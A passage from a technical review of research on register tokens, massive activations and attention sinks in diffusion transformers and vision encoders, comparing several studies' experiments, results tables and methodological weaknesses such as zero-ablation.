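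Part of the gain in pixel space reflects faster training. In the smallest pDiT, the gain shrank from 28% after 200 epochs (passes through the training images) to 21% after 600. In PixelDiT, a more elaborate pixel-space model, it fell from 18% after 80 epochs to 6% after 120.

The results conflict for encoder features, where Wu and colleagues report gains and Starodubcev and colleagues report losses of 14%. The encoder probably explains much of this conflict. SigLIP2 has severe outliers and no trained registers, so Wu and colleagues gave it a test-time register, an untrained extra token that Jiang and colleagues devised for encoders that are already trained. This alone lowered FID from 5.89 to 4.63. Also adding registers to the generator lowered FID only slightly further, to 4.58, and worsened the Inception score, another automatic measure of image quality, from 177 to 166.

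The DINOv2 encoder that Wu and colleagues used already had registers. Adding registers to the generator gave a gain of 0.19 over the baseline in their table, but only 0.03 over the other score they report for what appears to be the same baseline. Their results therefore show almost no benefit from generator registers when the encoder already has them. This does not explain why Starodubcev and colleagues found a loss instead of no change.

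The architecture doesn't seem to explain the gap between the two studies. When Starodubcev and colleagues used the pDiT architecture on DINOv2 features, registers still raised FID, from 9.40 to 10.12. The number of registers is also similar, 36 in one study and 32 in the other's main pixel-space setup. Training differs more, because Wu and colleagues changed the usual setup so that the network estimates the clean tokens, while Starodubcev and colleagues kept the original one, apart from a smaller batch size for their largest model. Neither paper repeats these comparisons with different random seeds, so chance could account for part of the gap.

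Placement matters in both studies, but not equally. Starodubcev and colleagues varied it in the 12-block pDiT, measuring FID after 120 epochs, and Wu and colleagues did so in their 28-block SigLIP2 model.

| Registers | pDiT, pixels | SigLIP2 features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.1 | 5.89 |
| About 35, from the first block | 11.9 | 5.54 |
| About 35, from roughly a third of the way in | 6.45 | 5.33 |
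| 4, from the same point | 8.37 | 5.47 |
| 1, from the same point | not tested | 6.16 |
| 100, from the same point | not tested | 5.58 |

Registers added from the first block didn't help in pixel space, but they still helped with SigLIP2 features. Where registers are added could therefore determine whether they help or hurt some models. But Starodubcev and colleagues implemented registers in their latent models the same way as in pixel space, so adding them too early probably doesn't explain why they hurt those models.

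In the SigLIP2 experiments, the generator still had high-norm tokens of its own after Wu and colleagues cleaned the encoder. Adding registers to the generator removed these tokens from the patches but improved FID by only 0.05. In pixel space, where there were no high-norm patches to remove, registers cut FID by about a quarter. The benefit of registers in a generator therefore seems to have little to do with removing outliers from the patches.

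Wu and colleagues' combined method, with registers in both the encoder and the generator, also improved results in larger tests. After 800 epochs, FID was 3.26 with the method and 3.85 without it. In a text-to-image model, the method raised the score from 42.6 to 46.6 on GenEval, a set of 553 prompts about things like counts, colors and positions. These tests don't show how much each kind of register contributed, but in the shorter SigLIP2 experiment, the encoder's register accounts for about 96% of the combined improvement in FID.

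The encoder's registers can hold information about the whole scene, so discarding them may lose some of it. *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026) recovers four of the encoder's register outputs after the generator has finished and passes them to the decoder, without changing the generator or the patches it produced.

### Why registers help where there were no outliers

Starodubcev and colleagues found that some registers become *norm sinks*, with very long vectors, while others have ordinary lengths and hold information about the image as a whole. The high norms arise mainly in the feed-forward block, which lengthened register vectors by up to 499 times in one layer, while attention changed them much less. Jiang and colleagues had also traced the high norms in OpenCLIP to feed-forward neurons.

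To see what the registers contain, the researchers trained linear classifiers on each register after the fifth block to predict the image's class. Accuracy was about 90% for the best registers, about 40% for others, and about 2% for the norm sinks. These models receive the class label as an input, so high accuracy may partly reflect the label rather than the image. Attention maps are better evidence of image content. In a picture of a bird, some registers attended to the jungle in the background and others to the bird, its beak or the branch, while the norm sinks showed no such pattern.

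With registers, patch vectors also became shorter throughout pDiT, which didn't happen with the ordinary patches of DINOv2. Neighboring patches became more alike, as measured by total variation (how much features differ from one patch to the next). This smoothing was strongest in the first fifth of generation, when the input is mostly noise and the model determines the main content of the image.

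Starodubcev and colleagues suggest that without registers, each patch has to carry global information as well as the detail it must predict, and that registers hold some of that global information instead. This would explain why pixel-space models gain most, since their patches had the longest vectors and the least smooth features of the three kinds of model. Encoder features typically have as many numbers per image as the pixels do (256 × 768), so the lower dimensionality of latent spaces, which they also mention, can't be the general reason.

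The placement results support a role for global content. pDiT kept improving with up to 32 registers, but only when they entered after the fourth block. If registers only had to absorb norm, they should also work from the first block, and one or two might be enough. Registers that entered at the start often ended up with neither a high norm nor much information about the class. The researchers suspect that the early layers don't yet contain meaningful content for registers to collect. Extra computation can't explain the gain, because registers in all 12 blocks used more computation than registers in the last eight and didn't help.

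Registers helped the smallest pDiT less when it was trained with representation alignment, a method that pushes the generator's internal features toward those of a pretrained vision encoder. With alignment, registers improved the model from 4.78 to 4.15 after 200 epochs, a gain of 13%, compared with 28% without alignment. The two methods probably correct some of the same weakness in the features. Starodubcev and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain why registers help.

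### Class tokens that act as registers

Some image generators already had extra tokens before anyone added registers to them. JiT, a pixel-space model from 2025, appends copies of the class label's vector to the image tokens, even though the label also reaches each block by another route. Adding these copies improved its images considerably. Starodubcev and colleagues found that these *class tokens* behave like registers, with some becoming norm sinks and others holding broad information about the image. The table compares FID for class tokens and registers.

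| Model | No extra tokens | Registers | Class tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest pDiT, 200 epochs | 7.39 | 5.30 | 4.71 |
| Smallest pDiT, 600 epochs | 4.80 | 3.80 | 3.71 |
| Largest pDiT, 600 epochs | 2.35 | 2.02 | 1.90 |
| PixelDiT, 120 epochs | 2.25 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| JiT, 953 million parameters (Wu and colleagues) | 30.34 | 23.14 | 15.51 |
| Compressed latents (Wu and colleagues) | 16.05 | 14.47 | 14.31 |
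| SigLIP2 features (Wu and colleagues) | 5.89 | 5.33 | 5.79 |

In the first four rows, registers with no class information give at least 73% of the improvement that class tokens give, so most of the benefit comes from having extra tokens at all. In Wu and colleagues' pixel-space test, however, registers give only about half. Class information may matter more there because the model had trained less and apparently ran without guidance, which would have strengthened the label's influence. With SigLIP2 features, registers do better than class tokens.

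Starodubcev and colleagues also turned the effect of registers into a sampling method, Register Guidance. At each step, they run the model once with its extra tokens and once without, then exaggerate the difference:

direction = direction without registers + w × (direction with registers − direction without registers)

If one entry of the direction is 2.0 without registers and 2.4 with them, a scale of w = 3.5 gives 2.0 + 3.5 × 0.4 = 3.4. In the smallest JiT model, where the registers are the class tokens, classifier-free guidance reached an FID of 3.71, Register Guidance 3.46, and the two together 3.32. The model has to learn to work without these tokens, so the researchers dropped them in 3% of training steps. Without this step, Register Guidance gave an FID of 13.13. Combining it with classifier-free guidance requires three runs of the model per step instead of two.

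Adding a register to an already trained model can also help a little. Li, Yang and colleagues trained a single register for FLUX.1 and left the rest of the model unchanged. The GenEval score rose from 67.1 to 68.9, but the existing sinks barely weakened. The bottom-left corner was the strongest sink in 2.7% of heads, down from 3.0%, and the new register was the strongest in only 0.5%. Because so little attention moved, the register may have helped mainly as a learned addition to the prompt.

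## What massive activations do in diffusion transformers

Every image token in a diffusion transformer has massive activations, whereas in a language model only a few particular tokens do, such as the start token. In the diffusion transformer, these activations always occur in the same few channels (fixed positions in the hidden state, also called dimensions). Gan, Tu and colleagues (2025) first described this pattern in *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations*. Researchers disagree about whether these channels contain little information about individual patches, control fine detail, or carry the content of the image.

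### Large values in every patch

In Stable Diffusion 3, the massive activations are in channel 810 of 1,536. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations Are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*, measured this channel in block 6 of 24, about halfway through generation. Its value ranged from 71 to 136 across patches and averaged 89.5, while the median entry of the hidden states was 0.60. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has its large values in channel 676 of 2,432, and FLUX.1 in channels 154 and 1446 of 3,072. These large values occur in all layers, and in an older model that generates ImageNet classes they appeared within the first 50,000 training steps. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which isn't a diffusion transformer, doesn't have them.

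These values are less extreme than those in language models. Channel 810 averages about 150 times the median, which counts as massive only because Gan, Tu and colleagues lowered the usual threshold from around 1,000 times the median to about 100.

This channel doesn't produce high-norm tokens, which fits the results of Starodubcev and colleagues. If the other 1,535 entries all had a magnitude of 0.6, an average patch vector in Stable Diffusion 3 would have a length of 93 and the longest would be 138, only 1.5 times as long.

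### How one channel grows in all patches

Each block of a diffusion transformer adds its output to the hidden state after multiplying it by a scaling factor:

new z = z + α × D(z, t)

Here z is a patch's hidden state, D is the block's output and t is the timestep. The factor α contains one number per channel. A small network computes α from the timestep and the prompt, so all patches share it. A large α in one channel magnifies the block's output in that channel for every patch.

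The table shows made-up numbers for two channels across three blocks. The ordinary channel has an α of 0.2, and the large-α channel has an α of 6. In the first patch, the blocks output 2, −1 and 1.5 in the ordinary channel and 2, 2.5 and 2 in the large-α channel. In the second patch, they output 1.8, 2.4 and 2.1 in the large-α channel.

| | Ordinary channel, first patch | Large-α channel, first patch | Large-α channel, second patch |
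| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After block 1 | 0.9 | 12.5 | 11.3 |
| After block 2 | 0.7 | 27.5 | 25.7 |
| After block 3 | 1.0 | 39.5 | 38.3 |

A large α produces a massive activation only if the blocks' outputs in that channel mostly have the same sign. Otherwise, the additions would cancel out. Gan, Zhao and colleagues found that α and the hidden states both peak in channel 810, and they conclude that α governs the pattern. The formula makes this very plausible, but their evidence is a match between two plots. Lowering α in that one channel would test the conclusion directly.

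They also compared the influence of the prompt and the timestep. In block 12, the average value stayed near 150 across 1,000 prompts but rose steadily as the model removed noise. They connect this rise to how diffusion models settle the layout first and the fine detail last. But the average in block 6 didn't rise in this way. It was 87.4 early in generation, 89.5 in the middle and 86.4 near the end. They intervene on Stable Diffusion 3 in block 6, so the rise in block 12 can't explain much about what that intervention does.

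### An obstacle to matching features

Gan, Tu and colleagues use a trained diffusion transformer to find matching points in two photographs, such as the left ears of two different cats. They add some noise to each photo, run it through the model, and take the hidden states from one block. They then match each patch to the patch in the other photo whose hidden state has the highest cosine similarity to its own.

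A large value shared by all patches makes cosine similarity a poor measure of how alike they are. Suppose two patches have the vectors (−44.5, 2, 0) and (−44.5, 0, 2). Their cosine similarity is 0.998, although only their first entries match. Without that entry, the similarity is 0.

Passing the hidden states through the model's own normalization layer, which rescales each channel using factors computed from the timestep and the prompt, solved the problem. With FLUX.1, this raised the share of correctly matched points on SPair-71k, a standard benchmark, from 29.9% to 65.3%. Setting the remaining large channels to zero raised it to 67.1%, compared with 57.7% for features from Stable Diffusion 2.1. The timestep mattered more than the prompt for the rescaling. FLUX.1 reached 60.9% with factors computed from the timestep alone and 20.3% with factors computed from the prompt alone.

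These results show that the raw features are bad for matching, but the normalization changes every channel, so the channels with massive activations may not be responsible for the whole gain. The step that specifically targets those channels added only 1.8 points.

Gan, Tu and colleagues also argue that the massive channels hold little local information, because their values vary little between patches relative to their size. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the largest channel was −44.51 ± 0.50, while the tenth largest was −0.18 ± 2.36. The argument is weaker for FLUX.1, where the second largest channel was −31.62 ± 8.50 and the tenth largest was −0.41 ± 3.16, so the massive channel varied more between patches in absolute terms. As with the encoder sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B, values with a large constant part may still differ in useful ways.

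### A driver of fine detail

Gan, Zhao and colleagues tested what the channels do during generation. In Stable Diffusion 3, they set channel 810 to zero in every patch after block 6 and let the remaining blocks run normally. The images kept their subjects, colors and layout, but lost texture and small features such as eyes and hair.

They then compared the altered images with the originals on four automatic scores, where a 50% win rate would mean no difference. The altered image scored higher only 2.8% of the time on HPSv2.1, which predicts human preferences, and 7.8% of the time on a score for aesthetic appeal. On two measures of how well an image matches its prompt, it scored higher 46.2% (BLIP) and 51.2% (CLIP) of the time. They conclude that the massive activations drive fine detail and have little influence on content.

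The scores support the second half of this conclusion better than the first. HPSv2.1 and the aesthetic score measure general appeal, so an image with unpleasant colors would also score worse. The evidence that *detail* in particular is lost comes mainly from looking at the images. The win rate also measures only how often one image is better, not by how much.

As a control, setting the same number of randomly chosen channels to zero had almost no visible effect. This control is weak because an ordinary entry is over 100 times smaller than a massive one. A stricter control removed about 50 times as many ordinary channels, to match the total absolute change. The resulting images kept their detail but had noise spread across them.

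Even this control isn't fully matched. Spreading a change evenly over 50 channels moves the hidden state only about one-seventh as far (1/√50) as making the whole change in one channel, even though the absolute changes have the same sum. The difference in the kind of damage is still interesting, because a weaker version of the same disturbance should have produced a milder loss of detail instead of noise.

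### Detail Guidance

Gan, Zhao and colleagues turned the damage into a way of improving images, called Detail Guidance. Like Register Guidance, it makes two predictions at every denoising step and exaggerates the difference between them. Here the second, damaged prediction comes from the model with its massive channels set to zero:

guided prediction = normal + w × (normal − damaged)

They used w = 1 for Stable Diffusion 3 and w = 4 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. Both predictions share all the computation before the intervention, which makes the method faster than classifier-free guidance. An image from Stable Diffusion 3.5 took 10.6 seconds instead of 15.7.

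The table shows scores without and with Detail Guidance. In the last two columns, the model also used classifier-free guidance, at a slightly lower strength when combined with Detail Guidance.

| Model | HPSv2.1 | Prompt match (BLIP) | HPSv2.1, with classifier-free guidance | Prompt match, with classifier-free guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 21.84 → 28.65 | 66.74 → 76.52 | 28.23 → 29.87 | 87.01 → 86.32 |
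| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 23.65 → 29.23 | 70.09 → 83.66 | 29.9 → 30.7 | 92.62 → 91.61 |
| FLUX.1 | 19.33 → 27.88 | 57.60 → 80.55 | 29.16 → 29.25 | 87.76 → 86.23 |

The gains are large without classifier-free guidance but small with it, and people normally run these models with guidance. Twenty people compared images from the combined method with images from classifier-free guidance alone, and they preferred the combined method mainly for detail and color.

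The third column seems to conflict with the idea that these channels affect only detail. Moving away from the damaged prediction raises the prompt match of FLUX.1 by 23 points, which shouldn't happen if that prediction lacked only detail. Either the BLIP model recognizes cleaner images more easily, or the channels also influence content.

We also can't learn much from the method's success about what makes these channels special, because guidance works with other kinds of damage too. Perturbed-attention guidance, which damages the attention maps instead, scored 29.20 on HPSv2.1 with Stable Diffusion 3, compared with 30.14 for Detail Guidance. On ImageNet, Detail Guidance improved FID from 9.52 to 5.77, but recall, which measures how much of the variety of real images the model covers, fell from 0.63 to 0.55. For a prompt describing the Mona Lisa as a Vogue model, Detail Guidance produced richer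 texture, but the result no longer looked like the Mona Lisa.

In a local version of the experiment, Gan, Zhao and colleagues set the massive channels to zero only in the patches that show a dog. The dog gained detail, while the cat next to it and the background hardly changed. They take this as evidence that each massive activation controls the detail of its own patch. But changing a patch in almost any way would probably affect that patch most, so they would need to repeat the experiment with other channels to show that the massive ones are special.

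### A carrier of content

In *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) study five models (FLUX.2-klein, Qwen-Image, SANA1.5 and two versions of FLUX.1) and reach a different conclusion. For each image and layer, they average each channel over the tokens and call the k channels with the largest absolute averages massive. They give three arguments that these channels carry the meaning of the image.

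When the massive-activation channels were set to zero in all layers and at all timesteps, image quality and prompt match both collapsed. Zeroing the same number of channels with the smallest averages had only a limited effect. In models that process text and image tokens with separate weights, zeroing the channels in the image tokens damaged image quality more, while zeroing them in the text tokens mainly reduced prompt match.

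The second argument is that the channels outline the subject. Turri and colleagues used the top 12 channels to sort the patches into two groups with a standard clustering method, then compared the result with a segmentation model's outline. In FLUX.2-klein, the overlap reached about 0.5 in the best layer, compared with about 0.2 for the 12 channels with the smallest averages. Random channels fell in between.

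An overlap of 0.5 means the outline is rough. The measure averages the overlap for the subject and the background, so labeling everything as background scores 0.35 when the subject covers 30% of the image. Turri and colleagues also took the values from the last denoising step, when the image is nearly finished. The advantage over random channels is clear, but it shows where information is present, not whether the model uses it.

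For their third and most direct argument, they generated two images from the same noise with different prompts, then copied the massive channels from the first generation (the source) into the second (the target). They did this only in the middle third of the layers and only in the patches containing the source's subject. The resulting image combined the two, for example by placing the source's subject in the target's scene.

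The joint score for a combination is its DINOv2 similarity to the source multiplied by its DINOv2 similarity to the target. In FLUX.1-schnell, the similarities were 42.4% and 47.5%, which gives a joint score of 20.1%. Copying the channels in all patches produced a result nearly identical to the source (96.3% similarity), with a joint score of only 3.0%.

Copying 1,024 channels worked best, except in SANA1.5, where 512 did. In FLUX.1, 1,024 is a third of all channels, which seems too many to call few. Turri and colleagues also report results for copying the same number of other channels. Each table cell gives the similarity to the source, then the joint score.

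| Model | Random channels | Smallest averages | Largest averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 22.6 / 14.8 | 34.0 / 18.6 | 42.4 / 20.1 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 36.7 / 18.5 | 30.3 / 17.4 | 61.4 / 19.2 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 50.7 / 19.1 | 51.2 / 19.2 | 58.0 / 19.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 4.9 / 4.0 | 5.2 / 4.5 | 48.6 / 18.0 |
| SANA1.5 | 65.1 / 16.0 | 61.8 / 15.7 | 71.3 / 15.7 |

The channels with the largest averages always transfer the most from the source, but Qwen-Image is the only model where the other channels transfer almost nothing. In FLUX.2-klein and SANA1.5, the channels with the smallest averages, which exclude the massive ones, produce equally good combinations, so content in these models seems to be spread over many channels.

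Turri and colleagues also used the method to put a subject from a reference photo into a new scene. In all five models, people preferred the results to those of TokenVerse, an existing method. This makes it useful, but the comparison doesn't test whether the massive channels are the reason people preferred the results.

### Do these findings conflict?

The experiments differ so much that most of their results can be true together.

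| Finding | Channels | Layers | What happens to the values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw features match badly | A few | One | Rescaled or removed after the model has run |
| Images lose detail | 1 in Stable Diffusion 3 | One | Set to zero |
| Images lose quality and prompt match | Different numbers | All | Set to zero |
| Channels outline the subject | 12 | One | Unchanged |
| Content moves between images | 512 or 1,024 | Middle third | Replaced with values from another image |

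The number of layers an intervention covers matters because later blocks can restore what it removes. In the example with an α of 6, if the large channel is set to zero only after block 2, block 3 would add 12 again. Stable Diffusion 3 has 18 blocks after block 6 that could restore the channel. Setting it to zero after every block prevents this recovery, so it should do much more damage than doing so after one block, even if the channel's role is the same.

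The number of massive channels depends on the definition. With a threshold of 100 times the median, FLUX.1 has two. Turri and colleagues instead ranked channels by their averages, which lets researchers choose how many to count, and most of the 1,024 channels they copied from FLUX.1-dev don't meet that threshold. Their copying experiment is therefore weak evidence about channels 154 and 1446.

Even the claims about local information conflict less than they seem to. A large constant shared by every patch dominates cosine similarity, but it doesn't affect the clustering method, which uses the distances between patches. Adding the same number to every patch leaves those distances unchanged. A channel can therefore ruin feature matching and still outline the subject. Gan, Zhao and colleagues themselves saw slightly higher values in channel 810 on detailed regions, such as a fox.

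Likewise, the pattern across patches can change with the prompt even if the average stays the same across 1,000 prompts. If half the patches have a value of 80 and the other half 100, the average is 90 whichever half contains the image's subject.

The one real disagreement left is whether the one or two largest channels matter for content. Testing this would require a single model, such as FLUX.1-dev, and a fixed set of channels. Researchers could remove only channels 154 and 1446, first in one layer and then in all layers, and separately copy only those two channels between images. If copying them transferred no recognizable content, the case that they carry meaning would be weak, even if removing them did a lot of damage.

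### Why setting values to zero can mislead

Both generation studies rely on setting activations to zero, which can exaggerate how much a model depends on what those activations contain. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) showed this for image encoders in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, which tested register tokens in DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. Setting DINOv3's registers to zero after every block cut classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%, a drop that could be misread as evidence that the registers hold vital information.

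They then replaced the registers with three more realistic substitutes: their average over many images, random noise with the same average and spread, and registers from other images. None of these contains information about the image being processed, yet accuracy stayed between 62.0% and 62.1%. Results for segmentation and point matching also stayed within about one point. This suggests that the network needs something resembling a register, but that the register's exact content isn't necessary for these tasks.

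A vector of zeros does so much harm because the network never receives one in training. It disturbs the next layer, and the disturbance grows with each layer after that. In DINOv3, a measure of how much the attention patterns changed was 0.18 in the last layer with zeros and 0.001 with averages. Tests with the substitutes can still show real dependence on content. When Parodi and colleagues replaced the class token with its average, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the level of guessing.

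Sun, Chen and colleagues had seen the same contrast with massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. There are good reasons to expect a similar problem in diffusion transformers, although neither result is about them. In Stable Diffusion 3, the lowest value of channel 810 in any patch was about 70, and zero is more than nine standard deviations below the channel's average.

Setting this channel to zero also strengthens all the others, because the next block first divides the hidden state by roughly its root mean square. Take a patch with 89.5 in channel 810 and entries of 0.6, with mixed signs, everywhere else:

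- With channel 810 intact, the root mean square is √((89.5² + 1,535 × 0.6²) / 1,536) = 2.36, so an entry of 0.6 becomes 0.25.
- With channel 810 at zero, the root mean square is 0.60, so the same entry becomes 1.0.

The next block receives every ordinary channel at about four times its usual strength. That could blur textures even if channel 810 contained no information about them. The stricter control of Gan, Zhao and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because removing about 50 ordinary channels hardly changes the root mean square.

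A better experiment would replace each massive channel's values with their average across patches at that layer and timestep, which removes the differences between patches but keeps the overall scale. If the images stay sharp, the channel acts mainly as a constant, much like the bias that Sun, Chen and colleagues found in language models. If the images still lose detail or content, the differences between patches matter. Researchers could also swap the values between patches, which preserves their full range.

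The copying experiment of Turri and colleagues is less exposed to this problem because it uses values the model produced. The combination of channels from two generations may still be unusual, but the coherent images suggest the model can handle it.

### Turning the channels down gradually

In July 2026, most of the same researchers published a follow-up to both earlier papers. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening Diffusion Transformers*, no longer set the massive channels straight to zero in Detail Guidance. They multiply them by a factor that depends on the timestep:

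ρ = 1 / (1 + exp(−12 × (t − 0.5)))

Here t runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished image). The factor is 0.99 at t = 0.9, 0.5 at t = 0.5 and 0.01 at t = 0.1. The damaged prediction therefore keeps its massive activations while the layout forms and loses them when the model adds fine detail. The method suppresses channels whose average size exceeds a chosen multiple of the median in a small set of test images.

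The paper tests the parts of this method separately on Stable Diffusion 3, without classifier-free guidance. The HPSv2.1 score was 21.84 with no Detail Guidance, 23.42 when the method suppressed random channels on the same schedule, 27.16 when it suppressed the massive channels by a fixed amount, and 28.65 with the complete method. Suppressing the massive channels raised the score more than suppressing random ones, though the random channels again had much smaller activations.

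The benefit of the schedule is less certain. The score of 28.65 is identical to the one the ICLR paper reported for setting the channel to zero, and the other scores for Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 in the main comparison also match that paper's results for zeroing. Two different methods are unlikely to agree to the second decimal in every case, so some of these numbers probably come from the older version.

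The follow-up also extends Detail Guidance to video, where the gains are small. In the 14-billion-parameter version of the video model Wan, adding Detail Guidance to classifier-free guidance raised the total score on a standard benchmark from 82.65 to 83.05.

For feature matching, the paper revises the earlier view that the massive channels hold little local information, arguing that they "should not simply be discarded" because their values form meaningful patterns across the image. After the usual rescaling, the new method adds these channels back after subtracting the average over patches and dividing by the spread. This removes the constant offset while preserving the differences between patches. With the figures for Stable Diffusion 3.5, a value of −44.01 would become (−44.01 + 44.51) / 0.50 = 1.

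Adding these patterns improved the score on SPair-71k from 64.4 to 64.7 and on a segmentation benchmark from 55.5 to 56.1, and it reduced depth-estimation error from 0.231 to 0.220. The improvements are consistent but small, which suggests that the ordinary channels already contain most of this information. The follow-up still holds that the massive channels drive detail in generation and have little influence on content, with the original zeroing experiment as its evidence.

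## Can the most-attended tokens be removed from an image generator?

Every image token in Stable Diffusion 3 has massive activations, so these don't distinguish one token from another. Attention is much less even. About halfway through the network, the most-attended token in a typical head receives almost 10% of the attention, in a sequence of more than 4,200 tokens. Wu and Summa (*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, ICML, 2026) hid the most-attended tokens from the rest of the model and found that the images matched their prompts as well as before. In July 2026, *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* reported that in another generator, Qwen-Image, the most-attended text tokens help preserve the identity of the object in the picture.

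### Finding the sinks and hiding them

Wu and Summa look for sinks afresh in each head and at each denoising step. They score every token j by its average incoming attention:

m(j) = [A(1, j) + A(2, j) + … + A(N, j)] / N

Here A(i, j) is the weight that token i places on token j, and N is the number of tokens. The k tokens with the highest scores are the head's sinks at that step. This definition has no minimum score, so every head has a sink, even if its attention is spread almost evenly.

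The first token in the sequence, the usual sink in a language model, had the highest score in fewer than 0.2% of cases. Of the three layers measured, attention was most concentrated in layer 12 of 24. The top token there received 9.5% of the attention, compared with 1.9% in layer 6 and 5.1% in layer 18. Attention was also more concentrated early in generation, when the image is mostly noise.

Wu and Summa intervene on a sink in two ways. On the *score path*, they add log η to the sink's attention score before the softmax. This multiplies the sink's weight by η before the softmax rescales all the weights to sum to one. To remove a sink completely, they subtract 10,000 from its score. On the *value path*, they leave the weights unchanged and replace the sink's value vector, for example with zeros. The table shows both for an invented attention head with a sink and two other tokens, whose value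 vectors are s, a and b.

| | Weights on sink, A, B | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 0.40, 0.36, 0.24 | 0.40s + 0.36a + 0.24b |
| Score path, η = 0.5 | 0.25, 0.45, 0.30 | 0.25s + 0.45a + 0.30b |
| Score path, full removal | 0, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.60a + 0.40b |
| Value path, zeros | 0.40, 0.36, 0.24 | 0.36a + 0.24b |

If the sink is a no-op, s is close to zero. Removing the sink through the value path then changes almost nothing, while removing it through the score path makes the rest of the output 1.67 times as large. If the sink is a broadcast, both interventions remove a substantial contribution. Running both on the same sinks would therefore help to show which kind they are.

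The value-path tests used only 32 prompts and seem to have targeted the wrong token. Their accompanying check measures attention on the first position in the sequence, which is almost never the sink. The evidence about the real sinks comes from the score-path tests.

### What the measures can detect

CLIP-T measures how well an image matches its prompt. It is the cosine similarity between the vectors that CLIP's image encoder and text encoder produce for them. *CLIPScore* (2021) introduced this kind of score for judging image captions. The score is much less sensitive to how objects are arranged than to whether they are present. *When Cultures Meet* (2025) warns that an image may score highly with the correct objects in the wrong configuration. For the prompt "a blue ball on a red cube", an image of a red ball on a blue cube might score nearly as high as a correct one.

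The preference score HPS-v2 comes from *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), which fine-tuned CLIP on 798,090 human choices between pairs of images.

LPIPS measures how different two images look. It relies on a finding in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) that the internal activations of neural networks track human judgments of similarity better than older formulas. *AEROBLADE* (2024) describes the calculation. Both images go through an image classifier, and a learned weight scales each channel of the activations in several layers. LPIPS is the distance between the two sets of activations, averaged over positions and added up over layers. Identical images score 0. A high score means an image has changed, but not necessarily for the worse.

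*GenEval* (Ghosh, 2023) tests composition more directly. It uses an object detector to check which objects are in an image, how many there are and where they are, and a second model to check colors. For the prompt "a photo of two ovens", the detector has to find two ovens. But the detector makes mistakes too. In an audit in *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of 227 images GenEval had marked as failures did satisfy their prompts.

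Wu and Summa took their 553 prompts from GenEval but did not use its detector. Their main results depend on CLIP-T and predicted preference.

### The prompt match survives

Wu and Summa generated two images for each prompt from the same random seed, one with the sinks and one without. The table shows the average changes in CLIP-T and HPS-v2, and the LPIPS distance between the two images.

| Tokens hidden in each head | Change in CLIP-T | Change in HPS-v2 | LPIPS |
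| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top token, layer 12 | −0.0005 | +0.0003 | 0.19 |
| Top token, layers 6, 12 and 18 | +0.0009 | +0.0001 | 0.24 |
| Top five tokens, layer 12 | +0.0011 | −0.0020 | 0.31 |

All three changes in CLIP-T are tiny. The unmodified model scored about 0.33, and Wu and Summa had set 0.002 as the largest change they would treat as negligible. Another table in the paper gives two of the changes with the opposite sign, but the discrepancy hardly matters for changes this small. The drop in HPS-v2 in the last row is statistically clear but less than 1%.

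CLIP-T also stayed about the same on 5,000 captions from COCO and on 100 prompts with SDXL, an older generator that isn't a diffusion transformer but has attention blocks. BLIP2-VQA, which scores images using a model that answers questions about them instead of CLIP, gave the images without sinks the same average score as the comparison images, with a 95% interval of about ±0.004.

The images themselves changed noticeably. To test whether this was specific to sinks, Wu and Summa compared hiding sinks with hiding randomly chosen tokens. They used 64 prompts and a stronger intervention, in which they averaged each token's incoming attention over all heads in layer 12 and hid the tokens with the highest averages from every head.

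| Tokens hidden | LPIPS, sinks | LPIPS, random tokens | HPS-v2, sinks minus random | Change in CLIP-T, sinks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.347 | 0.053 | −0.002 | −0.001 |
| 5 | 0.436 | 0.104 | not reported | −0.001 |
| 10 | not reported | not reported | −0.005 | −0.001 |
| 50 | not reported | not reported | −0.020 | −0.002 |

Hiding one sink changed the image more than six times as much as hiding one random token. Hiding five sinks changed it about four times as much as hiding five random tokens. In the sample panels, hiding the sinks changed the layout, viewpoint or style, but the images still showed what the prompt asked for.

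We can't learn much about sinks from the sixfold gap, because the comparison matched the number of tokens but not the attention they receive. An average token in this sequence gets about 0.02% of the attention, while a sink with nearly 10% gets about 400 times as much, so hiding the sink would be expected to have a larger effect. If the random tokens came from the whole sequence, most of them were also image patches, while the sinks are text. A fairer control would hide text tokens other than the sinks, or enough random tokens to match the sinks' total attention.

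Predicted preference fell when Wu and Summa hid ten or more sinks. Hiding 50 sinks lowered the HPS-v2 score by two points more than hiding 50 random tokens, with scores multiplied by 100 as in the Detail Guidance results. CLIP-T, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, showed no clear loss. However, the interval at 50 tokens runs from −0.008 to +0.004, much wider than the margin of 0.002, so 64 prompts are too few to show that the prompt match was unaffected.

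Removing the sinks changes the images, as a group, more than any of the ordinary changes Wu and Summa tried. On the GenEval prompts, FID between the original and altered images was between 432 and 996, compared with 115 for changing only the random seed and 331 for switching to a different sampler. These results cast some doubt on their argument that the altered images stay within the range of what the model normally produces. Nobody has asked people to judge whether the altered images look worse.

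The tests also covered only one layer in most cases, and never more than three of 24. GenEval prompts contain about eight tokens of actual content, so the 50 most-attended tokens, nearly all of them text, may well have included most of the prompt. Hiding all 50 in one layer still barely changed CLIP-T, presumably because the prompt reached the image through the other 23 layers. Hiding a sink in one layer could have little effect for the same reason, so a small effect doesn't show that the sink carries nothing.

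### Why almost all of these sinks are text tokens

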